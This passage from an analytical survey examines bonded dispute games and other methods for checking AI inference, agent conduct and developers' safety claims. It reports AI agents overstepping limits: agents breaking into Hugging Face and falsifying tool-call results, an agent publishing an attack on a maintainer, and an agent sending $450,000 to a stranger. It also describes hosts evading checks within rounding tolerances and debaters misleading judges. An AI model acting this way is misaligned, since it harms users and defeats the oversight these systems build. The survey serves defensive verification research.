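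Badash and colleagues have the checker imitate the host's GPU, which leaves the host's software unchanged. Their simulator reproduces the basic matrix operations of a known GPU on an ordinary processor. It matched the real chips in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices, and also on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The simulator is slow, but this would matter little to a referee who had to rerun only one operator. They have not yet built it into a whole model, and they say attention needs further reverse engineering.

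### One type of GPU and a committee

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service, which avoids differences between GPUs by allowing only one type. Each request names the model, GPU type, software versions and random seed, and any checker must use the same ones. In a test on two H100 machines, 10,000 runs of a set of 1,000 prompts gave identical results, even in the model's internal scores. No results matched between an A100 and an H100. Alves and colleagues report that their custom matrix software keeps 95 to 98 percent of the standard speed, so this approach slows the host far less than RepOps does.

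In EigenAI, a committee reruns the whole request instead of narrowing the dispute to one step, and its members vote on whether their output is identical to the host's. The committee is drawn from people who have staked money, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen. The host loses its stake unless at least two-thirds of the committee confirm its result.

Alves and colleagues write that a single honest checker is enough to detect fraud, but a checker who finds a mismatch must still persuade the committee before the fraud is punished. Alves et al. assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of all stake, but a randomly chosen committee can have a smaller honest share. If honest participants held exactly two-thirds of the stake, a committee of 30 equal members would have fewer than 20 honest ones about 40 percent of the time. The dishonest members could then take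 an honest host's stake. This would be much rarer if honest participants held more of the stake.

The service also encrypts prompts and answers. Committee members can decrypt them only inside an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. This protects the customer, but other watchers cannot tell whether an answer is wrong before they challenge it. They can ask for a random audit, which carries no penalty for the host.

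### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute game in which the parties compare numbers as well as hashes. Hosts can use different GPUs, and the game accepts results that differ by no more than ordinary rounding would explain.

Before the service opens, the model's owner publishes one hash covering all the weights and another covering the graph, which lists every operator and how they connect. The owner also measures how much honest results vary. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and recorded how far each operator's outputs differed between every pair of GPU types. At each percentile of these differences, up to the maximum, they took the largest value seen and multiplied it by three to set a tolerance. The owner publishes the tolerances with the hashes, so a host can't change them during a dispute.

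An owner who also hosts the model would have a reason to publish loose tolerances. Anyone with the right GPUs can repeat the measurements, but someone has to do this before customers rely on the tolerances.

For each answer, the host publishes a hash that covers the weights, the graph, the input, the output and details of its hardware and software. A challenger who reruns the model and finds a difference beyond the tolerances can open a dispute. It then proceeds as follows:

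1. The host cuts the graph into *N* consecutive slices. For each slice, it publishes hashes of the inputs and outputs and proves that the operators and weights belong to the published model.
2. The challenger reruns the slices and compares its results with the host's. It divides the difference at each percentile by the tolerance for that percentile.
3. The challenger picks the first slice with a ratio above 1 and thereby accepts the host's inputs to that slice.
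4. The host cuts the chosen slice into *N* smaller ones, and the process repeats until one operator is left.

Suppose the tolerance at the 90th percentile is 0.000003 and the host's output differs by 0.000004. The difference is 1.33 times the tolerance, so the challenger picks that slice even if every other percentile is within tolerance. A party that misses a deadline loses the round.

### Judging the last operator

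TAO has two ways to judge the remaining operator. The first uses a limit on rounding error that follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, each addition or multiplication can be wrong by at most a fraction *u* = 2<sup>−24</sup> of its result. For a sum of *n* numbers, the total error is therefore at most

(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

times the sum of their absolute values. This limit assumes that every rounding error points the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, a limit of about 4*u*√(*n* − 1) holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent. For a sum of 4,097 numbers, this second limit is 16 times as tight.

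The challenger asks the host to prove that its output is within the error limit of a reference result, and the host loses if it can't. Nobody has to trust a committee, but the coordinator that holds the bonds must check the proof correctly. Yao and colleagues prefer the tighter limit, but it depends on an assumption about how rounding errors behave, and they give no false-alarm rate for it.

If the output is within the theoretical limit but outside the measured tolerances, the challenger calls for a committee. Each member reruns only the disputed operator, which takes far less computing power than running the whole model, and the majority decides. For the two language models Yao and colleagues examined, the measured tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times as tight as the theoretical limits. The hardest cases therefore go to the committee, and deciding them correctly requires most of its members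 to be honest, as well as the challenger.

### What the tests covered

Yao and colleagues tested TAO on two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). They ran the tests on RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100 GPUs. On Qwen3-8B, TAO's required software settings increased response time by 0.3 percent. That figure compares two 32-bit versions of the model, so it doesn't include the slowdown from switching from a faster 16-bit version.

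With two-way splits, a dispute took 11 to 13 steps and required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of one forward pass (a single run through the model's graph). The challenger also had to run a full pass beforehand to discover the problem. Cutting the graph into more slices reduced the rounds for BERT-large from about 11 to about three, and Yao and colleagues recommend eight to 12 slices.

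These figures are for a single forward pass, and a language model runs one for every token it generates. The parties to a dispute over a 500-token answer would first have to find the token where their results diverged, which would add about nine two-way steps to Qwen3-8B's 13. Yao and colleagues describe this extension but report no test of it. The pass they measured was also short, at 485 billion operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, that corresponds to an input of about 30 tokens.

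Recording each answer on Ethereum used about 226,000 units of gas, and a dispute used about 2 million. At 1 gwei per unit and $2,500 per ETH, that is about 57 cents per answer and $5 per dispute. Most chat answers would not be worth 57 cents, so a host would have to record many at once.

Yao and colleagues also simulated a cheating host that knew all the tolerances. The host used an optimization method to add small errors throughout the computation, steering the model toward a chosen wrong output while keeping each operator's error within its tolerance. They tested this attack on three of the models, but not on Stable Diffusion.

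| Limit on errors | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerances | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, assuming independent errors | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | up to 58.6% | 0% | up to 12.6% |

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. None succeeded under the measured tolerances, even when Yao and colleagues tripled them. They also found no false alarms in 1,000 honest inputs, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 in a million answers.

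The zero success rate is also weak evidence about close calls between two tokens. For each attack on Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues sorted the possible next tokens by how far their scores fell below the top token's, divided them into fifths, and picked a random target from each. Even in the closest fifth, the average target scored so low that it was tens of millions of times less likely than the top token. A dishonest host would more likely promote the second-ranked token.

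The failed attacks suggest this could work. Under the measured tolerances, they still narrowed the gap on Qwen3-8B by an average of about 0.8 points on the model's scoring scale, enough to reverse the order of two tokens when one is about twice as likely as the other. In the models Cooper and colleagues tested, the top two tokens were within 0.1 points at about 1 percent of positions. If Qwen3-8B is similar, a host could choose between two tokens at five or more places in a 500-token answer and stay within every tolerance. Usually this would change only the wording, but it could reverse a close yes-or-no ruling.

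Yao and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule, such as always taking the alphabetically first of two nearly tied tokens. This would remove most of the host's freedom if the rule covers gaps as wide as the host can create. The host would keep a little freedom near the threshold for a tie, where a rounding difference can determine whether two tokens count as tied. Cooper and colleagues found no level of precision, short of identical arithmetic, that eliminates such switches.

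TAO's tolerances also have to be kept up to date. A new GPU or software version may cause differences between honest results that the original measurements didn't cover, so a host that upgrades before the tolerances are updated could lose a dispute. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring and approving new configurations before hosts use them.

### Proof instead of a dispute

A host could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model correctly. Anyone can check such a proof quickly without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof can also hide the weights or the prompt.

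Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the result, but that estimate is now out of date for some systems. *Sable* (2026) reports proving a 64-layer language model's computation in 92 seconds, for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens. If proving took 10,000 times as long as running the model, the run would have taken about nine milliseconds, far too short for a model of that depth to read the input and write 16 tokens. As recently as December 2025, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reported that a proof for one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model took hours. It proposed using enclaves for most answers and requiring proofs for a random 1 percent or fewer.

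The 92 seconds exclude the time the prover first needs to compute a commitment to the weights, which it can reuse for every answer, and the time it needs to prepare the software on each new machine, which is about 24 minutes. Sable can currently prove correctness but can't hide private data, because its developers haven't built the mode for that.

Other results cover smaller models or different tasks. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and projects a proving time of about two minutes on 12 GPUs for a model the size of GPT-2, but it measured complete layers only up to a much smaller size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns training. Its proving time for a 512-token check rose from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so it grew much more slowly than model size. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters.

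A proof that takes a minute and a half per answer is too slow and probably too expensive for ordinary chat, but it may be acceptable in a dispute. The host would publish answers as usual and produce a proof only when someone posted a bond against one. Newer rollups settle disputes this way. The method would replace 13 or more rounds with a single reply and remove the need for a committee. A possible disadvantage is that the host would have to run the model with exactly the arithmetic that the proof covers. Allen and colleagues note that many proof systems use simplified numbers, so the proven output can differ from the ordinary model's.

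Allen and colleagues also describe a statistical check that needs much less computation. The host commits to all the internal values from a run, and the checker follows one random path backward through the network, testing whether the values along it are consistent with the published weights. This adds only milliseconds to the host's work and produces a result immediately. The check works against a host that runs a different model, which is the most likely fraud, but researchers have not yet made it secure against a host that invents the internal values.

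### What the host has to disclose

| Method | What the result must satisfy | Who must be honest | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | identical bits | one party to the dispute, and the referee | weights, input and RepOps |
| EigenAI | identical bits | holders of two-thirds of the stake | the same type of GPU and access to the decryption key |
| TAO, theoretical limit | within possible rounding error | one challenger, and the coordinator | weights and input |
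| TAO, committee | within measured differences | one challenger, most of the committee, and the coordinator | weights, input and tolerances |
| Cryptographic proof | a valid proof | nobody, if the cryptography is sound | the proof and the published hash of the weights |

Verde and TAO suit open models. If the weights are secret, the owner has to authorize particular checkers. Yao and colleagues suggest that regulation or contracts could arrange this. The public would then depend on the checkers that the owner or a regulator had chosen, and a customer who suspected fraud couldn't test the answer independently.

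The checker also needs the exact input, which is often longer than what the customer typed. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt. This alone changed up to 38 percent of the answers between tests run on different days. The host therefore has to commit to the complete text the model received, including any hidden instructions.

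Most chat services choose tokens partly at random, so it also matters who picks the random seed in the claim. A host that could choose the seed freely could generate a hundred answers, publish the one it liked best, and pass every check described here. EigenAI puts the seed in the customer's signed request, which prevents this unless the customer and the host collude.

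## Can the game check an agent's conduct or a developer's statements about a model?

Re-execution can show what a model computed, but not whether an agent had permission to delete a database. To settle that, a referee needs a reliable record of what the agent did and a rule precise enough to apply to it. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya, Christin and Fanti describe a working system that tries to provide both.

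### Promises with money behind them

In verifiable agent insurance, the asserter is the company that provides the agent. It makes a standing promise covering every session, instead of a separate claim about each one. A promise consists of a predicate that checks a session's record, the predicate's settings, a fixed payout, and a reserve to fund it. In the earlier example of an approved list for email, the payout might be 0.1 ETH per breach, from a reserve that starts at 1 ETH. The provider publishes hashes of the predicate and its settings, so it can't weaken the promise after a complaint.

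Hua and colleagues wrote five kinds of predicate. These check that:

- destructive actions had permission
- actions stayed within a set scope
- payments went to approved merchants and stayed under a cap
- messages went only to permitted recipients
- the agent kept within limits on the number or total value of its actions

The evidence comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Whenever the agent uses a tool, a recorder in the harness notes the tool's name, inputs and result, along with any permission the user gave. It then signs a checkpoint, which contains a hash of all the records so far, and sends it to the user. If the provider later changes or deletes a record, the records will no longer match the user's checkpoint. The recorder also signs an announcement of each call and waits for the user's software to store it before the call runs, to stop a provider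 from running a tool and never signing the record.

A user who finds a breach files a complaint with a bond and the latest checkpoint. The provider then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which both sides have to trust. The verifier checks the record against the hashes and runs the predicate. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that sends nothing, or sends records that don't match, loses automatically, because otherwise it could win by withholding the evidence.

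Hua and colleagues filed 16 complaints on Base's live network for less than a cent each. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from its records before publishing the records' hashes. Of these two, only the complaint with a signed checkpoint succeeded.

Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recorder correctly at every point where the agent can use a tool, and that the agent can't tamper with it. A dishonest provider could leave one tool unrecorded. Tampering by agents is also a realistic danger. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

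### How many violations it found

Hua and colleagues tested the predicates on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents read material that contains hidden malicious instructions. In τ³-bench, customer-service agents follow an airline's or a shop's written policy. In ClawsBench, agents do office tasks. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, the team also tried an updated harness that kept better records.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Found with original records | Found with better records | False alarms with better records |
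|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | not tested | 16 of 194 (original records) |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The 79.8 percent figure counts AgentDojo at its original score. With the original records throughout, the false-alarm rate was 6.7 percent.

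AgentDojo supplies 60 percent of the violating runs, and without it the detection rates fall to 18.4 percent with the original records and 59.2 percent with better ones. AgentDojo is an easy case because each attack has a fixed goal, such as sending money to the attacker. One of the promises forbade messages containing the phishing link used in an attack, which a real provider would not know in advance.

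On τ³-bench, most of the improvement came from giving the agent a tool for requesting permission. The harness could then record the user's approval of an exact action, which had previously appeared only in the conversation. The predicates still missed 110 violating runs. In 81 of these, a verifier would have needed to know whether something the agent told a customer came from the customer, came from the tools, or had no source.

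The labels are uncertain too. AgentDojo has its own test of whether an attack succeeded. For the other two benchmarks, three language models labeled every run independently, and the majority label was used. Two people then labeled 30 runs from each benchmark and resolved their disagreements. The models' majority label matched theirs on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. However, the models caught only one of the five violations that the people found in the ClawsBench sample. The people also agreed with one of the five ClawsBench alarms listed as false in the table.

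Most false alarms came from applying the rules literally. In 15 of the 22 cases, the user had authorized a recipient in ordinary prose. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, which was not on the promise's list of allowed recipients. The agent did what the user asked, but the provider would have to pay under the contract.

A dishonest user could exploit this by asking the agent to email an unlisted address, waiting for it to comply, and collecting 0.1 ETH. Hua and colleagues consider deliberate provocation fair because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user writes. A provider would then have to either make its agent refuse many reasonable requests or promise very little.

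False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use than in tests full of violations. Suppose an agent breaks a promise in 1 percent of 10,000 sessions, and the detection and false-alarm rates measured with better records still hold. The predicates would flag about 80 real violations and 730 innocent sessions. If the user in every flagged session complained, about nine in ten payouts would be for innocent sessions.

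### A queue for the reserve

A 1 ETH reserve can fund ten payouts of 0.1 ETH. Filing a complaint sets aside 0.1 ETH of the reserve until the verdict, so an eleventh simultaneous complaint has to wait. The contract funds complaints in the order users filed them, whatever order the verifier decides them in. If the verifier upholds a complaint that is still waiting, the user recovers the bond at once but gets the payout only after an earlier complaint fails or someone adds money, which the provider is not obliged to do.

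The provider also isn't required to increase the reserve as the number of users grows. If a faulty update made the agent break the same promise in a thousand sessions on one day, the reserve would pay only the first ten people to complain, and the provider would need 100 ETH to pay everyone. The capital it needs grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous complaints, as a challenger's does in BATTLE.

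A provider that finds a reliable way to trigger a violation can also do so in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself. It can't jump ahead of complaints that users have already filed, but the reserve would be empty when later ones are filed. Hua and colleagues call this a one-shot attack because everyone can see the empty reserve and the provider loses its reputation. Losing its reputation is a weak deterrent for a provider that can start again under a new name.

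### Repairing the damage first

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, proposes Recourse, a system that tries to undo the damage an agent causes before paying for it. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, Recourse first restores a saved copy. The bond then pays only for the remaining harm, such as lost rows and downtime, using a formula the parties agreed on beforehand.

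If signed receipts contain everything the formula needs, Recourse sends the claim to UMA, a service that accepts a statement unless someone disputes it in time. If the evidence is incomplete or the rule needs interpretation, arbitrators decide. Receipts for the UMA route must come from the database company or another independent source, or be checkable by anyone against public data. None of the working versions meets that standard yet, because the agent's operator controls all the test systems and signs all the receipts, so under Recourse's own rules, their claims would go to arbitration.

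The system also avoids some of the queuing. Before allowing a new action, it checks that the bond covers all open exposure plus the largest payout the action could cause. This limits how many actions the agent can have open at once, and the agent has to stop when its bond is fully committed. In simulations with a bond of ten times the maximum payout, the bond covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16.

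Bonded coverage cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with repair alone, also in simulation. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain therefore didn't increase compensation, though it would make refusing to pay harder for the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the transaction fees for an undisputed claim on Base at $278, but they assume a price of 50 gwei per unit of gas. At the price Hua and colleagues paid on Base, the fees would be about 3 cents.

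### When nobody can write the test

Some rules need interpretation. In one of the nine real incidents that Hua and colleagues examined, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A recorder could capture the article, but no predicate can decide whether it is defamatory.

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes letting people rule on such claims and letting others challenge their rulings. When someone disputes a result, the network selects one or more verifiers, who also have bonds at risk. Their ruling opens another challenge window, during which a new challenger can dispute it and have new verifiers decide. This continues until a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full window.

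The appeals process therefore has no final authority. Appeals end when nobody is willing and able to pay for another round, so the last ruling stands because nobody contests it, just as an unchallenged claim does. Shi and Joo assume that somebody can always detect and demonstrate an error at a finite cost, and they set bonds on that basis to make errors unprofitable. This assumption suits a false calculation much better than a dispute about defamation, where the next verifiers may hold a different opinion.

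More appeals don't necessarily make the outcome more accurate. If every panel is right 80 percent of the time and the loser always appeals, the final ruling is right 80 percent of the time, however many appeals there are. Appeals help if later panels are better, or if parties with weak cases tend to give up sooner. But a party may also give up because it has run out of money.

Shi and Joo limit their system to tasks where someone can feasibly prove an error. They also want each deployment to publish standards for ambiguous tasks, such as whether the spirit of an instruction overrides its wording. Whoever writes those standards would have much of the power that the appeals are supposed to spread. The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often real disputes would end correctly.

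### Committees and token votes

A simpler arrangement is to let a committee make the final decision. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for checking a model's written reasoning. The system splits the reasoning into small steps and sends each to auditors, which are computer programs, language models or people, depending on the step's difficulty. The auditors commit to their votes before revealing them, so they can't copy each other, and may lose money for a wrong vote. Huang and colleagues state that the system gives correct results even if up to 30 percent of participants are malicious.

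In the worked example, 10 percent of human auditors are malicious and the rest make mistakes 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a committee of five auditors from this pool, deciding by majority, would be right about 73 percent of the time, and a committee of 25 about 91 percent. If the same persuasive argument misled most of them, adding members would help much less.

Paying auditors correctly is also difficult. Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest auditor would gain an average of three units per step and a malicious one would lose four. These payoffs depend on knowing which votes are correct. Without an answer key, the system can only compare each vote with the others, so a malicious majority would collect the rewards and honest auditors would pay the penalties.

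UMA's token holders vote on disputed statements, and the betting market Polymarket uses UMA to decide which bets have won. Token votes give more influence to people with more money, who may also have a financial stake in the answer. If voters earn more by siding with the majority, they also have a reason to predict how others will vote instead of examining the evidence.

A token vote like UMA's is a poor way to settle a claim worth more than the cost of a majority of the votes, because someone who can acquire that majority can decide the outcome. An AI developer defending a major product could have such a claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that attackers could not sway UMA with briefly borrowed tokens, because each dispute has a fixed bond, but that bond limits only what the disputing parties have to pay.

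### Debate before a weak judge

AI debate is meant to help a judge who doesn't understand the whole problem. Two AI systems argue about a claim and narrow their disagreement until a person can judge what is left. This resembles the halving search for computations, but in that search the honest party has the true intermediate states and can see where the other side's states differ. In a debate, the honest party may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

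In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a debater who falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both sides know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, which can be practically impossible, so the honest opponent can only guess.

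The solution lets the opponent express this uncertainty. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one. If the false range could equally well be any of the ten, the estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover can't find a large error in those estimates, so it gains very little.

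For an honest prover to win on average, it must be able to answer every subclaim, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

*ρε*.

Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it. If two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one flawed study can reverse the conclusion, and *ρ* is 50. An honest asserter loses if its only correct arguments are too unstable, and in a bonded game it would also forfeit its money.

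The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. It also requires the estimator to do more computation than the prover, and the extra computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The theorems also assume that the person's final judgment is correct. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

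*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for each question. The prover states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent can then either win by showing that the argument is too unstable or choose a subclaim to pursue. If the prover falsely claims that two-thirds of studies support its conclusion, it must be wrong about at least a quarter of those studies, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a 25 percent chance of finding an error.

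That chance shrinks at every level, and after five levels it may be as low as 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 debates to catch the lie with 95 percent probability. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

Bonds could reduce the need for repetition. A liar with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being caught would lose money on average if its bond were more than 1,023 times its gain, so a lie worth $1,000 would require a bond of about $1 million. A bond could also pay for an opponent, which outsiders would otherwise have little reason to supply, but it would not improve the judge.

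The judge's ability varies in experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, especially those with less confidence in their first answer. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did better than the other oversight methods tested, but all of them became less reliable as the overseen AI grew stronger. Better evidence also won't stop a debater from misleading a judge by how it frames true evidence, a danger described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

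### Three statements by a developer

A developer might post a bond to back a test score, a statement that it followed its safety policy, or a claim that its model is safe. A challenger would need different evidence to contest each.

| Statement | What a challenger must see | Who could rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 90 percent on this test." | the model, questions, settings and grading program | a program, or a tester with private access |
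| "We followed our safety policy." | internal measurements and records of decisions | a reviewer with access to both |
| "The model is safe." | no fixed set of evidence would settle it | experts, a regulator or a court, by judgment |

The test score is the easiest to dispute. If the developer publishes a batch commitment to all 1,000 graded answers, a challenger can point to one that is wrong, and the referee only has to check that answer. Canetti and colleagues use a similar step in refereed learning. When two rivals report different results, the referee looks up one of the disputed results and then relies on whichever rival reported it correctly.

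The developer also has to fix the random seeds or state a margin of error. If the model has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right, honest reruns of the test will mostly score between 88 and 92 percent. If the model is secret, the referee must be able to query it and confirm that it is the one the developer tested. A rerun would not show whether the model had seen the questions in training, so challenging that would require access to the training data.

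Compliance with a safety policy is harder to judge, as a dispute about Anthropic's research shows. In August 2026, the company reported a large speedup from using AI in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

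A bond on "less than 2" would depend on a difference that nobody can measure reliably. METR later estimated something related but separate, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. To make such a statement enforceable, the developer would have to commit to one method of calculation before knowing the result.

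Even an expert with inside access may not reach a yes-or-no verdict. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A smart contract can pay out on a finding like this only if someone has decided beforehand how likely a breach has to be.

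METR had far more access than an ordinary challenger could expect. Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, but they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

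METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check it. Anyone appealing METR's ruling would have to post a bond without seeing the main evidence. A second reviewer could do better only if Anthropic granted the same access. Even then, the two reviewers might disagree, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

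Verifiable agent insurance suggests a partial solution. A developer could publish hashes of its internal evidence along with its statement and agree to lose the bond if it later refused to show that evidence to a chosen reviewer. The evidence could stay private, and the reviewer could use the hashes to tell if anyone had altered it, but not whether the developer had left something out.

A reviewer can also judge the argument without deciding whether the conclusion is true. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, after reading the unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. A developer could post a bond on the claim "our report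 supports its conclusion", but the ruling would depend on expert judgment, and the conclusion could be true even if the developer lost.

"The model is safe" is too broad a claim for any of these methods to check. Shi and Joo suggest a narrower promise, "the model rejects prohibited content", which challengers could dispute while the model is in use. Testing can't prove that a model never produces such content, although a single transcript can disprove it. A promise about the failure rate is more realistic. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one request in a million gets a prohibited answer, a tester would need about 3 million random requests without a failure. Even that would be weak evidence of how the model responds to attackers, who choose their requests carefully.

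The length of the challenge window is also a problem. If the window closes after a month, the developer loses none of its bond over a flaw found in the second month. If it stays open, the bond is locked for as long as people use the model. The evidence might also be dangerous to publish, for instance if a transcript explains how to build a weapon, so the referee would have to examine it in private.

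### Harms larger than the bond

Small guaranteed payouts could still be useful. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally cap liability at 12 months of fees. But they also describe an agent that sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A payout of 0.1 ETH, or roughly $250, would hardly matter to that agent's owner. A much larger payout would require a larger reserve and give users more reason to provoke violations.

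For a very large harm, no realistic bond would cover the damage or fully deter the developer. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the developer has posted a $1 billion bond. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss from the bond is only $10 million. If the developer expects to earn $50 million from the release, the bond will not deter it. A larger bond would be a stronger deterrent, but the developer can't post more money than it has.

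Money also can't make leaked data secret again or undo a death. Recourse therefore excludes public leaks, irreversible transfers and physical harm, even when a contract caps the payout for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require approval before an agent takes any action that could cause one of these harms.

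## Who would have a reason to challenge, and how large must the bonds be?

A host that secretly serves a cheaper model gains only a fraction of a cent per answer, but the bond needed to deter it also depends on how often somebody checks. Yao and colleagues take the rate of checking as given when they calculate the penalty for TAO, their dispute game for model outputs. But volunteers who rely on rewards for income check only when they expect to find fraud, and the bond needed to keep them checking can be a hundred times larger.

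### The penalty that deters a host

In TAO, an output may face a random audit, with probability *φ*, or a voluntary challenge, with probability *φ*<sub>ch</sub>. Let *ε*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a check misses a real fraud. The chance of catching a cheat is then

*d* = (*φ* + *φ*<sub>ch</sub>)(1 − *ε*<sub>1</sub>).

Let *C*<sub>p</sub> be the cost of running the promised model, *C*<sub>p</sub>′ the cost of running the cheap substitute, *S* the penalty, and *ε*<sub>2</sub> the chance of convicting an honest host. The host collects the same fee either way. According to Yao and colleagues, honesty pays better if

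*S* > (*C*<sub>p</sub> − *C*<sub>p</sub>′) / (*d* − *ε*<sub>2</sub>).

If cheating saves $0.002 per output and the system catches 5 percent of cheats, the penalty must exceed $0.04 to deter cheating. If the system also wrongly convicts 1 percent of honest outputs, the penalty must exceed $0.05.

This formula counts wrongful convictions on every honest output, including those nobody checks. If only checked outputs can lead to a conviction, and checks cover 5 percent of outputs, a 1 percent error rate raises the required penalty only to about $0.0404. The difference matters for unreliable tests such as the agent-insurance predicates in the previous section, which had a false-alarm rate of 7.4 percent. At that rate, no penalty would work under the published formula, because the system would convict honest hosts more often than cheats. If errors occur only in checked cases, a penalty of about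 $0.043 is enough.

The formula also covers only the money a host saves on computing. Yao and colleagues assume that producing a chosen wrong answer costs the host far more than its fee, so they set no penalty for it. But a host might earn much more than its fee by reversing a close yes-or-no ruling. At the same 5 percent detection rate, if the false ruling were worth $10,000 to the host, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000.

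The penalty must also stay large after the first conviction. Many services take only part of a host's stake for each offense, so the host has less to lose next time but saves just as much by cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, calculate that the initial stake must be larger than the single-offense formula suggests, by a factor of at least

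1 + *δas* / (1 − *δ*),

where *a* is the chance of an audit, *s* the share of the stake taken, and *δ* roughly the chance that the host is still in business the next day. With *a* at 1 percent, *s* at 20 percent and *δ* at 95 percent, the host needs 3.8 percent more stake. However, Shang and colleagues also estimate that only 0.5 to 1.5 percent of operators leave each day, which puts *δ* at about 98.5 to 99.5 percent. The host then needs 13 to 39 percent more. Taking the whole stake at the first conviction removes the problem, though it also makes a wrongful conviction much worse.

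### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a check costs $0.004 and one output in 1,000 is false. A volunteer then spends an average of $4 on checks to find one false output. To make a profit, even a volunteer who receives the whole penalty needs it to exceed $4, which is 100 times the $0.04 that deters the host.

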